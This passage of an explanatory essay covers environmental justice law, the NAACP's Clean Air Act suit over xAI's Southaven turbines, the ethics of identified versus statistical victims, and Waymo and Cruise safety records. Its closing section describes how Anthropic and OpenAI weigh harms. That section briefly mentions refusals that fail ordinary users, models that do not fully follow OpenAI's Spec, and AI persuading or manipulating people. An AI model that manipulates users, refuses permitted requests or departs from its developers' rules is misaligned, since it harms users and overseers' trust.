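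The protest did more for research than for Warren County. In 1983 Congress's auditors looked at the four hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states that were not attached to an industrial plant, including the new one in Warren County, and found that three were in mostly Black communities. Four sites are too few to establish a pattern, but the United Church of Christ then commissioned a national study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). It found that minorities made up on average 24% of residents in ZIP codes with one commercial hazardous waste facility, and 12% in those with none. Race predicted where these facilities were better than income did.

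Douglas Anderton and colleagues challenged this in 1994, with funding from the waste industry. They compared census tracts, which are usually smaller than ZIP codes, and found no consistent national link between race and where facilities were located. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha showed in 2006 that the result depended on the method. Many facilities are near a tract boundary, so a tract comparison treats people across the street as unexposed. When researchers counted everyone within three kilometres of a facility, people of colour made up 56% of residents, compared with 30% elsewhere.

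The present racial gap is well established, but it is less certain whether companies chose minority neighbourhoods or poorer people moved in later because homes were cheap. Vicki Been and Francis Gupta (1997) found no good evidence that companies had placed facilities disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods between 1970 and 1990, though they did find it for Hispanic neighbourhoods. Mohai and Saha (2015), again measuring by distance, found that most of the racial gap existed before the facilities arrived.

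President Clinton responded to this research in February 1994 with Executive Order 12898. He told federal agencies to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of their actions on the health and environment of minority and low-income people. Agencies began to discuss such effects in their environmental reviews, which neighbours could read and dispute. But the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court, and any later president could cancel it, as President Trump did on January 21, 2025.

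### Civil rights law and pollution permits

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 seemed to offer something stronger. It forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those of state agencies that issue air permits. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies added rules against practices that affect groups unequally, much like the disparate-impact rules in hiring.

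Residents of a heavily polluted, mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood in Camden, New Jersey, used those rules against a cement plant. On April 19, 2001, a federal judge blocked the plant because the state had checked its emissions against national standards without considering how much they would add to the neighbourhood's existing burden. Five days later the US Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama's English-only driving test. The Court held, five to four, that private people can't sue to enforce the rules on unequal effects. An appeals court threw out the Camden order that December.

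Since then, people without proof of intent have had to complain to the agency that provides the money, which can be very slow to reach a finding. In 1992 people near Flint, Michigan, complained to the EPA about a planned power station. In January 2017, when the power station had been running for about two decades, the EPA found that state officials had treated Black residents worse than others during the public hearings.

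In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules without first inviting public comment. Those rules covered the police forces, courts and other bodies it funds. The EPA has a separate rule for state environmental agencies, but President Trump's order of April 2025 calls for the repeal or amendment of all such rules under Title VI. People near a polluting plant can still sue over intentional discrimination, but that is very hard to prove when all an official did was approve a permit.

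### A state that must refuse some permits

A law that New Jersey passed in 2020 went further than any federal rule. It counts a neighbourhood as overburdened if at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents belong to a minority or a recognised tribe, or at least 40% of its households have limited English. A company that wants to put a major source of air pollution, a large waste plant or certain other facilities in such a neighbourhood must publish a study of the area's existing burdens and hold a hearing. If the facility would leave the neighbourhood worse off than others, the state must refuse permission unless the facility serves a compelling public interest of the people there. State rules do not count jobs or other economic benefits as such an interest.

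The law gives neighbours a hearing but no veto. Their main protection is a limit on the total burden, which applies whether or not they are well organised. The law would cover a data centre's gas plant if the plant were large enough to count as a major source. But it protects only neighbourhoods that meet at least one of three demographic thresholds, so a sick, heavily polluted neighbourhood just below all three gets nothing from it.

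### Whether local vetoes stop useful projects

If every town can refuse, a project that would help millions may have nowhere to be built. Local opposition to data centres is strong. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, counted $64 billion of American projects delayed or cancelled amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Delays accounted for about $46 billion of this, and some of the delays may have had other causes. Fearn reported that the opposition has since spread to state politics, with many states voting in November 2026 to limit or ban new data centres.

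A local *moratorium*, a temporary halt to approvals, often changes a project or moves it elsewhere. In August 2025, after residents objected to a data centre near the city's drinking-water wells, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium, which gave it time to write rules. The same month, Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre that would have used a great deal of water. The developer switched to a design that used much less and continued on county land. A few cases can't show how often this happens, and statewide bans would leave developers fewer places to go.

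Moving a project can shift its harms to people less able to resist it. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued in *Dumping in Dixie* (1990) that when better-off white communities kept out unwanted facilities, companies put them in Black communities, where they met less resistance. Olson's and Wilson's reasoning also suggests that a veto is most useful to people who can organise. A limit like New Jersey's guards against this shift better than a veto does.

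A veto doesn't always lead to refusal, either. Finland gives municipalities a veto over nuclear waste sites, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept one. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, so its consent was unusually easy to get. In the United States, Congress overrode Nevada's objection to the Yucca Mountain waste site in 2002, but Nevada kept fighting and the site has never opened.

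Offering money instead of a say can backfire. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) surveyed residents of a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept the site, but only 25% did when the interviewers offered yearly compensation. These were survey answers, not votes, but they suggest that some people who would accept a burden as a public duty won't accept it for money.

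*Community benefit agreements* give local groups both a say and compensation. In these contracts, a developer promises the groups jobs, housing or money in return for their support. In 2001 the developer of a sports and entertainment district in Los Angeles promised a coalition of about 30 groups affordable housing, parks and a target for jobs at a living wage. But in Brooklyn, some of the groups that signed the 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards took money from the developer, who never hired the independent monitor that the agreement required. How well these agreements work depends much on who signs for the community and whether anyone can enforce the promises.

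In a simpler arrangement, the Memphis city council in 2025 reserved a quarter of the city property tax from xAI's data centre for neighbourhoods within five miles. This gives those neighbourhoods some of the gains but no control over the pollution.

### A gas plant without an air permit

xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, ran on gas turbines that residents of Boxtown, a historically Black community, had already fought, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The county health department eventually issued a permit for 15 turbines that required modern pollution controls. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away.

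The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, is suing over the Southaven plant and sets out its version of events in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental agency that it planned to install temporary turbines. Four days later, the agency replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would remain for less than 12 months.

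By the end of August xAI had 18 turbines on the site. It had 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026, and court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The first 27 could generate at least 495 megawatts, which the NAACP compares to the needs of 400,000 homes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that one of the turbine models weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries.

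The NAACP alleges that 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 182 tons of fine particles a year. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons of nitrogen oxides. The nitrogen oxide figure rises to 2,508 tons with 33 turbines, and in October the NAACP's lawyers put it above 5,000 tons in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). These figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements, and actual emissions are lower if some turbines stand idle.

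The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) describes the nearby community as predominantly Black. One NAACP member who lives less than a mile away has survived cancer and has a heart condition, as has her husband, and she worries about gardening and walking outside. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP together with Earthjustice, cites a study that found that fine particles from the planned permanent plant would raise health risks as far away as North Memphis.

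xAI denies that the turbines have caused any breach of air standards. It points out that regulators officially class the area as meeting the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The American Lung Association, on the other hand, gave the counties on both sides of the state line an F for ozone in 2026. Both can be right, because the association uses its own grading method and an official classification can lag behind recent readings.

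Residents did get a hearing on the permanent plant that will replace the temporary turbines. Mississippi officials took comments in Southaven in February 2026 and approved 41 turbines in March. The NAACP (2026) complained that the final hearing took place on an election day, nearly three hours from the people affected, and the plant's opponents appealed in April. The permit still seems to have made a large difference to emissions. xAI's subsidiary expects the permanent plant to emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about 10 tons per turbine, compared with a potential 64 tons for each of the first 27 turbines. This comparison is rough because the turbine models differ.

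### The attempt to end the lawsuit

Under the Clean Air Act, private citizens can sue a polluter if regulators don't. The NAACP gave the required 60 days' notice in February 2026 and sued on April 14. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it asked for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. To get one, it has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour the order.

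On June 15 the federal government asked to join the case and for the court to dismiss it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the suit threatened national security because the turbines power Grok, xAI's AI model. In an attached statement, the Pentagon's chief AI officer described Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on classified networks. The officer said Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, an attack on Iran.

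The government's legal argument, which didn't depend on any of this, was that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law, so it could end a citizen's suit for reasons that no judge may review. Mississippi also opposed the suit. Its governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and that stopping the turbines would badly disrupt the state's economy, as Our Tupelo reported. The EPA's administrator joined the federal motion in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). Yet in January the EPA had written that it historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, as the NAACP pointed out at the time.

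In September, before the judge had ruled, the government appealed. xAI supported the appeal in an October 12 brief, telling the appeals court that the American military relies on Grok for targeting in a continuing conflict. xAI argued that shutting down the turbines would effectively stop Grok from working, affect hundreds of millions of users, and lose the company billions of dollars. It also argued that the turbines are temporary, since a state order sets a retirement date for each one and the company had already removed nearly a dozen. The appeals court refused to pause the case.

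### What the judge has decided

On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government may join the suit but can't end it. She reasoned that Congress had let citizens sue when regulators decline to act. The government can block such a suit only by bringing its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently, which it had not done. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that she called the national security argument irrelevant to the request for dismissal. Four days after the ruling, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case, asking her to declare that the government can end the suit.

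On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Mississippi had given xAI fair notice that it considered the turbines exempt, but held that the court did not have to follow the state's view, Stan reports. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

| Disputed point | NAACP | xAI and the government | Judge Brown |
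|---|---|---|---|
| Are the turbines "mobile sources"? | No, they stand on concrete and connect to gas and power lines | Yes, they are on trailers and the state exempted them | No |
| May the NAACP sue? | Yes, Congress allowed it | No, enforcement belongs to the executive branch | Yes |
| May the government end the suit? | No | Yes, for reasons a court can't review | No |
| Did xAI break the Clean Air Act? | Yes, it had no permits and too few controls | No, the state approved the turbines in writing | Undecided |
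| Is the plant harming people's health? | Yes, it adds to the risk of heart and lung disease | No, monitoring and modelling show no breach of air standards | Undecided |
| Should the turbines stop for now? | Yes | No, Grok would cease to work | Undecided |

In late November 2026, the October 30 ruling was still the latest entry in Earthjustice's list of developments in the case. The injunction may matter little if it takes much longer, because xAI expects to finish the permanent plant in early 2027.

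### Four verdicts on Southaven

The net-benefit view should compare running the turbines with pollution controls, as well as running them as they are and stopping them. Suppose each ton of nitrogen oxides does $10,000 of damage to people's health. At 5,000 tons a year, the damage is $50 million, far less than the billions xAI says it would lose in a shutdown. But catalytic controls of the kind the Memphis permit requires can remove about 90% of these gases and prevent $45 million of that damage a year, so on this view xAI should install them if they cost less than that. The national security benefit also depends on the alternatives to Grok. If two other models can do the same classified work, the loss from stopping Grok is only what it adds beyond those two. The loss could be larger if the shutdown also affected those models, and xAI says the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude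 and Google's Gemini.

On the compensation view, even a complete victory for the NAACP would fall short, because any penalties go to the US Treasury. The neighbours would get cleaner air but no money for the pollution they have already breathed. The penalties may not deter xAI much either, since the maximum for one violation over a full year is about $45 million, or 0.2% of its $20 billion investment. The separate suits over noise could bring some neighbours money, but mostly for disturbance and lower home values. Someone who develops heart disease in ten years will struggle to link it to the plant.

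Voorhoeve's principle rules out weighing the convenience of Grok's ordinary users against a neighbour's early death. It allows soldiers' lives to be weighed against that death, so the Pentagon's argument is at least admissible. European judges would then ask whether a milder measure would have served the same purpose. It probably would have, since the NAACP says xAI had put suitable controls on 14 of the 33 turbines by April. Someone who considers only each neighbour's risk beforehand might judge the plant more leniently, because it may add very little to any one person's chance of dying.

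The case against xAI is clearest on the participation view, and it doesn't depend on the disputed emissions. The state exempted the turbines within four days, without a hearing, and the neighbours had no formal say before xAI turned them on. The later hearings concerned a different set of turbines. The best reply is that elected officials, including the governor and the president, wanted the plant to run. But Congress is elected too, and it gave citizens the right to sue when such officials decline to act. And many of the people downwind live in Tennessee, so they can't vote for Mississippi's governor.

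## Does a known victim count for more than an unknown one? The case of driverless cars

The neighbours of the Southaven plant are identified victims, whereas the pedestrians whom driverless cars will hit next year are statistical ones. On the net-benefit view, this distinction doesn't matter because one death is as bad as another. Others think an identified victim has a stronger complaint than someone who runs a small risk. The disagreement affects how much one injury should count against a system that may prevent many.

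### A gift that costs a thousand lives a year

Guido Calabresi, who helped devise the three rules for protecting entitlements, used to give his law students a hypothetical. An evil deity offers society any gift it wants, as long as the gift doesn't save lives. In exchange, the deity will choose a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused, Calabresi wrote in 1985, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010). He then asked them how the gift differed from the car, which by his figure killed about 55,000 people a year.

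American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, the 1,000 lives the deity takes each year come to $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. Someone who judges by total benefits and harms should accept the gift if it is worth more than that.

The gift differs from the car because the deity kills people in exchange for it, whereas road deaths are a side effect of driving. Drivers also usually choose to drive and can take care, though a child on the pavement hasn't chosen anything. The students seem to object to accepting a fixed number of deaths in exchange for comfort. They can't be favouring known people over unknown ones, since nobody knows beforehand whom the deity will pick. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) describes Calabresi's view that accident law contains the same conflict, because it treats life as beyond price and also puts a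 price on it.

Calabresi later dropped the condition that the gift can't save lives. Driverless cars resemble the later version, since they will kill some people and may save more.

### What the experiments found

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but few will react to news that, without a sales tax, hospitals will get worse and slightly more patients will die.

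Readers know the girl's age and can picture her, so she differs from the patients in several ways. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tried to test the effect of identification alone. They gave each participant $10 and then took it back from some of them, chosen by lot. Those who kept their money could give part of it to someone who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. People who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave more than those who drew it afterwards, although the number told them nothing about the person. In a second study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen which family on a list they would help than when it had yet to choose.

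Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic ran a better-known experiment in 2007, using a real child's story. Participants had earned $5 for a survey and could donate some of it. They gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced their sympathy for Rokia.

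Later studies have found a much weaker effect or none. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. In an experiment by Tobias Lesner and Ole Rasmussen (2014), a charity wrote to 25,797 past donors, and a letter about one victim did not raise significantly more than a letter about many. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2007 experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect.

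These failed replications tested appeals that told a child's story, so they don't refute the 2003 result about drawing a number first. Still, it would be rash to explain a regulator's reaction to a crash by a bias that is this hard to reproduce among donors. The experiments also can't settle whether favouring a known victim is a mistake, because that depends on what people owe each other.

### Judging by each person's risk beforehand

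The philosopher Johann Frick gave such an argument in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualism is the family of theories that includes Scanlon's. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one kind.

| | What happens to the million children |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, but each has a paralysed leg for life |
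| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% risk of death, so about 1,000 die |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 are fully healthy, but 1,000 children whom doctors can already name will die because of a genetic trait |

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths, so someone who judges only by the total must treat them alike. Frick thinks the government may choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, but may not choose vaccine 3.

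He asks what a parent would choose for one child. A 0.1% risk of death is frightening, but a sensible parent might well accept it to spare the child a disability that is otherwise certain. If the gamble is good for one child, it is also good for each of the others, so giving the vaccine to all of them wrongs nobody. This reasoning fails for vaccine 3, because each of the 1,000 named children would certainly die instead of living with a limp. Sparing the other children a limp can't justify that to them.

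Philosophers call this approach *ex ante* because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. It lets a contractualist accept everyday activities that put others at some risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles against adding up harms work only for a few odd cases. Nearly everything people do carries some risk to others, and she writes that the principles "would rule out all action" if they applied to those risks too.

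### Judging by what actually happens

Critics such as Michael Otsuka judge a policy *ex post*, by how people end up. They point out that about 1,000 children will die under vaccine 2 just as surely as under vaccine 3, even though no one can name vaccine 2's victims in advance. With a million separate risks of 0.1%, the chance that every child survives is effectively zero.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve turned this into the principle that one should decide as one would with full information. Suppose an official learned which 1,000 children vaccine 2 would fail. On Frick's own reasoning, the official would then have to reject the vaccine, whoever the children were. If the official knows this in advance, it is hard to see why not knowing who they are should make the vaccine acceptable.

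In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a release over Florida will cause one known resident, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg. The problem becomes sharper if we extend the case so that the only alternative is a release that will kill one Floridian at random. Each of the roughly 23 million residents would then face a 1-in-23-million risk of death, and so have a far weaker complaint than Bob's. Comparing prospects one person at a time therefore favours the release that kills someone over the one that takes Bob's leg.

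The ex ante view can also give people a reason to stay ignorant. If a genetic test could identify the 1,000 children but officials decide not to run it, vaccine 3 starts to look like vaccine 2. A company might avoid finding out which of its users are in danger. The best answer is probably to count only the uncertainty that would remain after a reasonable effort to find out, but this makes the view less simple.

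Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects Frick's priority for identified people and recommends an amended ex post view. Anyone who accepts such a view has to explain why society may permit flying or driving, which is certain to kill somebody. One explanation is Scanlon's, that an activity is permissible if people take reasonable precautions.

Neither side has a decisive argument. Frick's reasoning is most persuasive when everyone runs the same risk and gets the same benefit, as with vaccine 2. Everyday risks are rarely like that. Frick divides his vaccine case into separate gambles with equal risks, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that routine activities can't be divided this way. Someone who walks past a robotaxi depot every day runs more risk from the cars than a passenger who takes one twice a year.

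### What Waymo's record can show

Much depends on whether driverless cars reduce risk for everyone. The largest body of evidence is Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). It also found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58).

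Waymo paid for this work, and its employees did most of it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, whose methods the analysis uses, list Waymo as their employer. But they published the main methods in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo releases the data so others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, independently reached a similar figure of 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

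IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. So the evidence covers only one company's cars, in a few cities without much snow.

It is also too early to say much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be involved in roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Chance alone could easily produce one or five. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* criticises the industry for "declaring victory on safety" before it can be confident about the death rate. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but these numbers could still miss a rare software fault that kills people.

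Another complication is that many driverless cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes that met a severity threshold, people were hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had someone in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside the car or out, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates have also fallen by 82%, a measure that doesn't depend on whether the car is empty.

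Empty trips also expose other people to risk without taking anyone anywhere. According to a California Assembly document, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. If the same share holds elsewhere, Waymo has about 1.28 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger. That is still 66% below the human rate, compared with 82% below when empty miles are counted.

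### Whether the risk moves to someone else

Total injuries could fall while injuries to one group rise. Suppose 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians die in a city each year, and driverless cars change this to 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the change is justified on the net-benefit view. Under Frick's approach, pedestrians could object because each of them faces a higher risk than before so that people in cars can be safer.

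Waymo's figures don't show a shift of that kind. They show fewer injury crashes of every type for which there is a clear result.

| Injury crashes over 271 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
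| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Jang found that in the more serious ones, other vehicles hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as it hits the vehicle in front. Human drivers who follow too closely cause many of these crashes, so better software can prevent only some of them.

When risk falls for every group, the two philosophical approaches mostly agree. Each pedestrian has better prospects beforehand, and fewer are hurt. A pedestrian hit by a Waymo can complain that a human driver might have missed them, but if humans had been driving, more pedestrians could have complained that a Waymo might have missed them.

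However, crash figures leave out some of the people driverless cars put at risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis getting in its way. Stopping when confused makes a car less likely to crash, but the stopped car can block a fire engine. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) similarly argues that when software plans a car's movements to reduce the risk the car calculates, it can increase the risk to other road users.

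Nobody has shown definitively that any of the 74 incidents hurt someone. But if a patient dies because an ambulance arrives four minutes late, no crash database will record the death. Eleven of the incidents were near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That may only reflect how often the emergency services go there, but the people who rely most on those services also lose most from delays, and few of them may ever ride in a robotaxi. For this reason, Koopman and Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a company should avoid transferring risk even when total risk falls.

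California has since adopted rules that require driverless cars to leave any area officials close off during an emergency and bar other driverless cars from entering, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This protects firefighters and their patients with very little inconvenience to passengers.

### How regulators reacted to Cruise and Waymo

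On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

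The DMV said it acted because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It said officials first saw a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video, in some meetings over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

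California's action against Waymo three years later involved no injuries. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

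The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). But Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May for the same reason, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company began to return to freeways in July.

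### Bias, or a reasonable response to new information

Someone who judges by total harm can criticise both decisions for the injuries that robotaxis would have prevented. At Waymo's injury-crash rates on city streets, moving a million miles of travel back to human drivers causes about three extra injury crashes.

That calculation doesn't work for the freeway ban, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. The DMV therefore had no good estimate of the net benefit to weigh against the incidents. It did not restrict the city service, where the evidence is strong.

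A single incident also reveals more about a driverless car than about a human driver. If a person drives into a construction zone, other drivers are no more likely to do so. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a fleet has a serious problem with construction zones. A fleet with the problem has a 90% chance of an incident in a given month, and a fleet without it has a 10% chance. After one month with an incident, the probability of a serious problem is

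(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

After a second such month it is 81%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator can reasonably act on a few incidents that barely affect the crash rate. When the incidents continue after a recall, the regulator also learns that the repair didn't work.

Koopman and Widen explain that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looks for a defect it can link to a pattern of losses, and hasn't historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall. A carmaker can't excuse faulty brakes by showing that its airbags save more people than the brakes kill. This approach is sensible whenever the company can fix the fault and keep the benefit. The same reasoning supports keeping bans on driverless cars short and narrow, because a software update can repair every car at once.

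The suspension of Cruise is harder to judge, because it covered every street in the state and the badly injured woman's story was widely known. Sympathy for her may have made the response faster or broader. But the crash showed that the car could lose track of a person underneath it and drive on. Cruise also left out the worst part when it reported the crash, and a regulator that relies on a company's reports can't easily supervise a company that does that. Either problem would have been a good reason to suspend the permits even if the woman had escaped unhurt.

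In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). He died, whereas the woman in San Francisco survived. Unless investigators find that the Waymo did something wrong, his death is much weaker evidence against the software than the dragging was, and a regulator who banned Waymo because of it would be reacting to the victim rather than to the evidence.

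## How AI companies decide when a few users are badly harmed

Regulators reacted to Cruise and Waymo only after incidents on the road. Before such incidents, a company decides largely by itself how much risk its product may pose, and the leading AI developers have published some of the rules they use.

### What the companies tell their models to weigh

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude, describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. Under the constitution's "heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values", Claude should consider how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they agreed to the risk. Claude should weigh these factors against the value of an answer to the person asking, and Anthropic warns that refusing to help also has downsides.

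Many people send Claude nearly the same message, so Anthropic asks it to imagine all the plausible senders and choose the best response for the whole group. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, and 15 of them are thinking of suicide. A refusal would fail the 9,985 who want to avoid an overdose, but an answer that also mentions a crisis line may serve almost everyone. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others. It also lists a few things Claude must never do whatever the benefit, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. So Anthropic mostly uses net-benefit reasoning, with a few absolute limits of the kind the rights view requires.

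OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set three goals for the company: to make useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to protect itself "from legal and reputational harm". Users and developers could change most of the rules, but not the "root" rules, one of which forbade the model to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania. If someone wrote that they had lost their job, couldn't pay the rent and wanted to know where to buy a rope, the model was supposed to offer support and not name a shop. This inconveniences a few people who only need a rope, but protects someone who may be about to attempt suicide.

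OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the absolute prohibitions unchanged, but thinks OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm when it explains what root rules are for.

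| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Claude weighs how bad and how reversible a harm is | Absolute bans on helping with violence, child abuse and other severe harms |
| Breadth | Harm to more people counts for more | No general rule on numbers; some bans concern mass harm and others protect single victims |
| Vulnerability | More care with users who seem to be minors or at risk | More care with users who show signs of crisis, and room for stricter rules by age |
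| Benefit | Claude weighs it against the harm | The model should help as much as it can within the limits |

Both documents describe how a model should behave in a conversation. Neither company states in them how many users would have to be badly harmed before it withdrew a product. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so some users will get answers the Spec forbids.

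### A threshold of thousands of deaths

OpenAI's main rules for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers only risks of "severe harm". Under the framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The worked example falls far short of this. Its $150 million in losses is less than a thousandth of $200 billion, and even if all 500 people harmed had died, the toll would not reach the thousands. Lawmakers have set lower thresholds that still exclude such cases. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deaths in separate incidents would not meet that definition, even if 51 teenagers died in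 a year.

OpenAI defends its high bar on the reasonable ground that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safeguards address many lesser harms. But the framework doesn't specify how much lesser harm would be too much. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI also removed from the framework the risk that a model might persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. The company therefore now expects to find some of the harm from persuasion and manipulation after it has happened.

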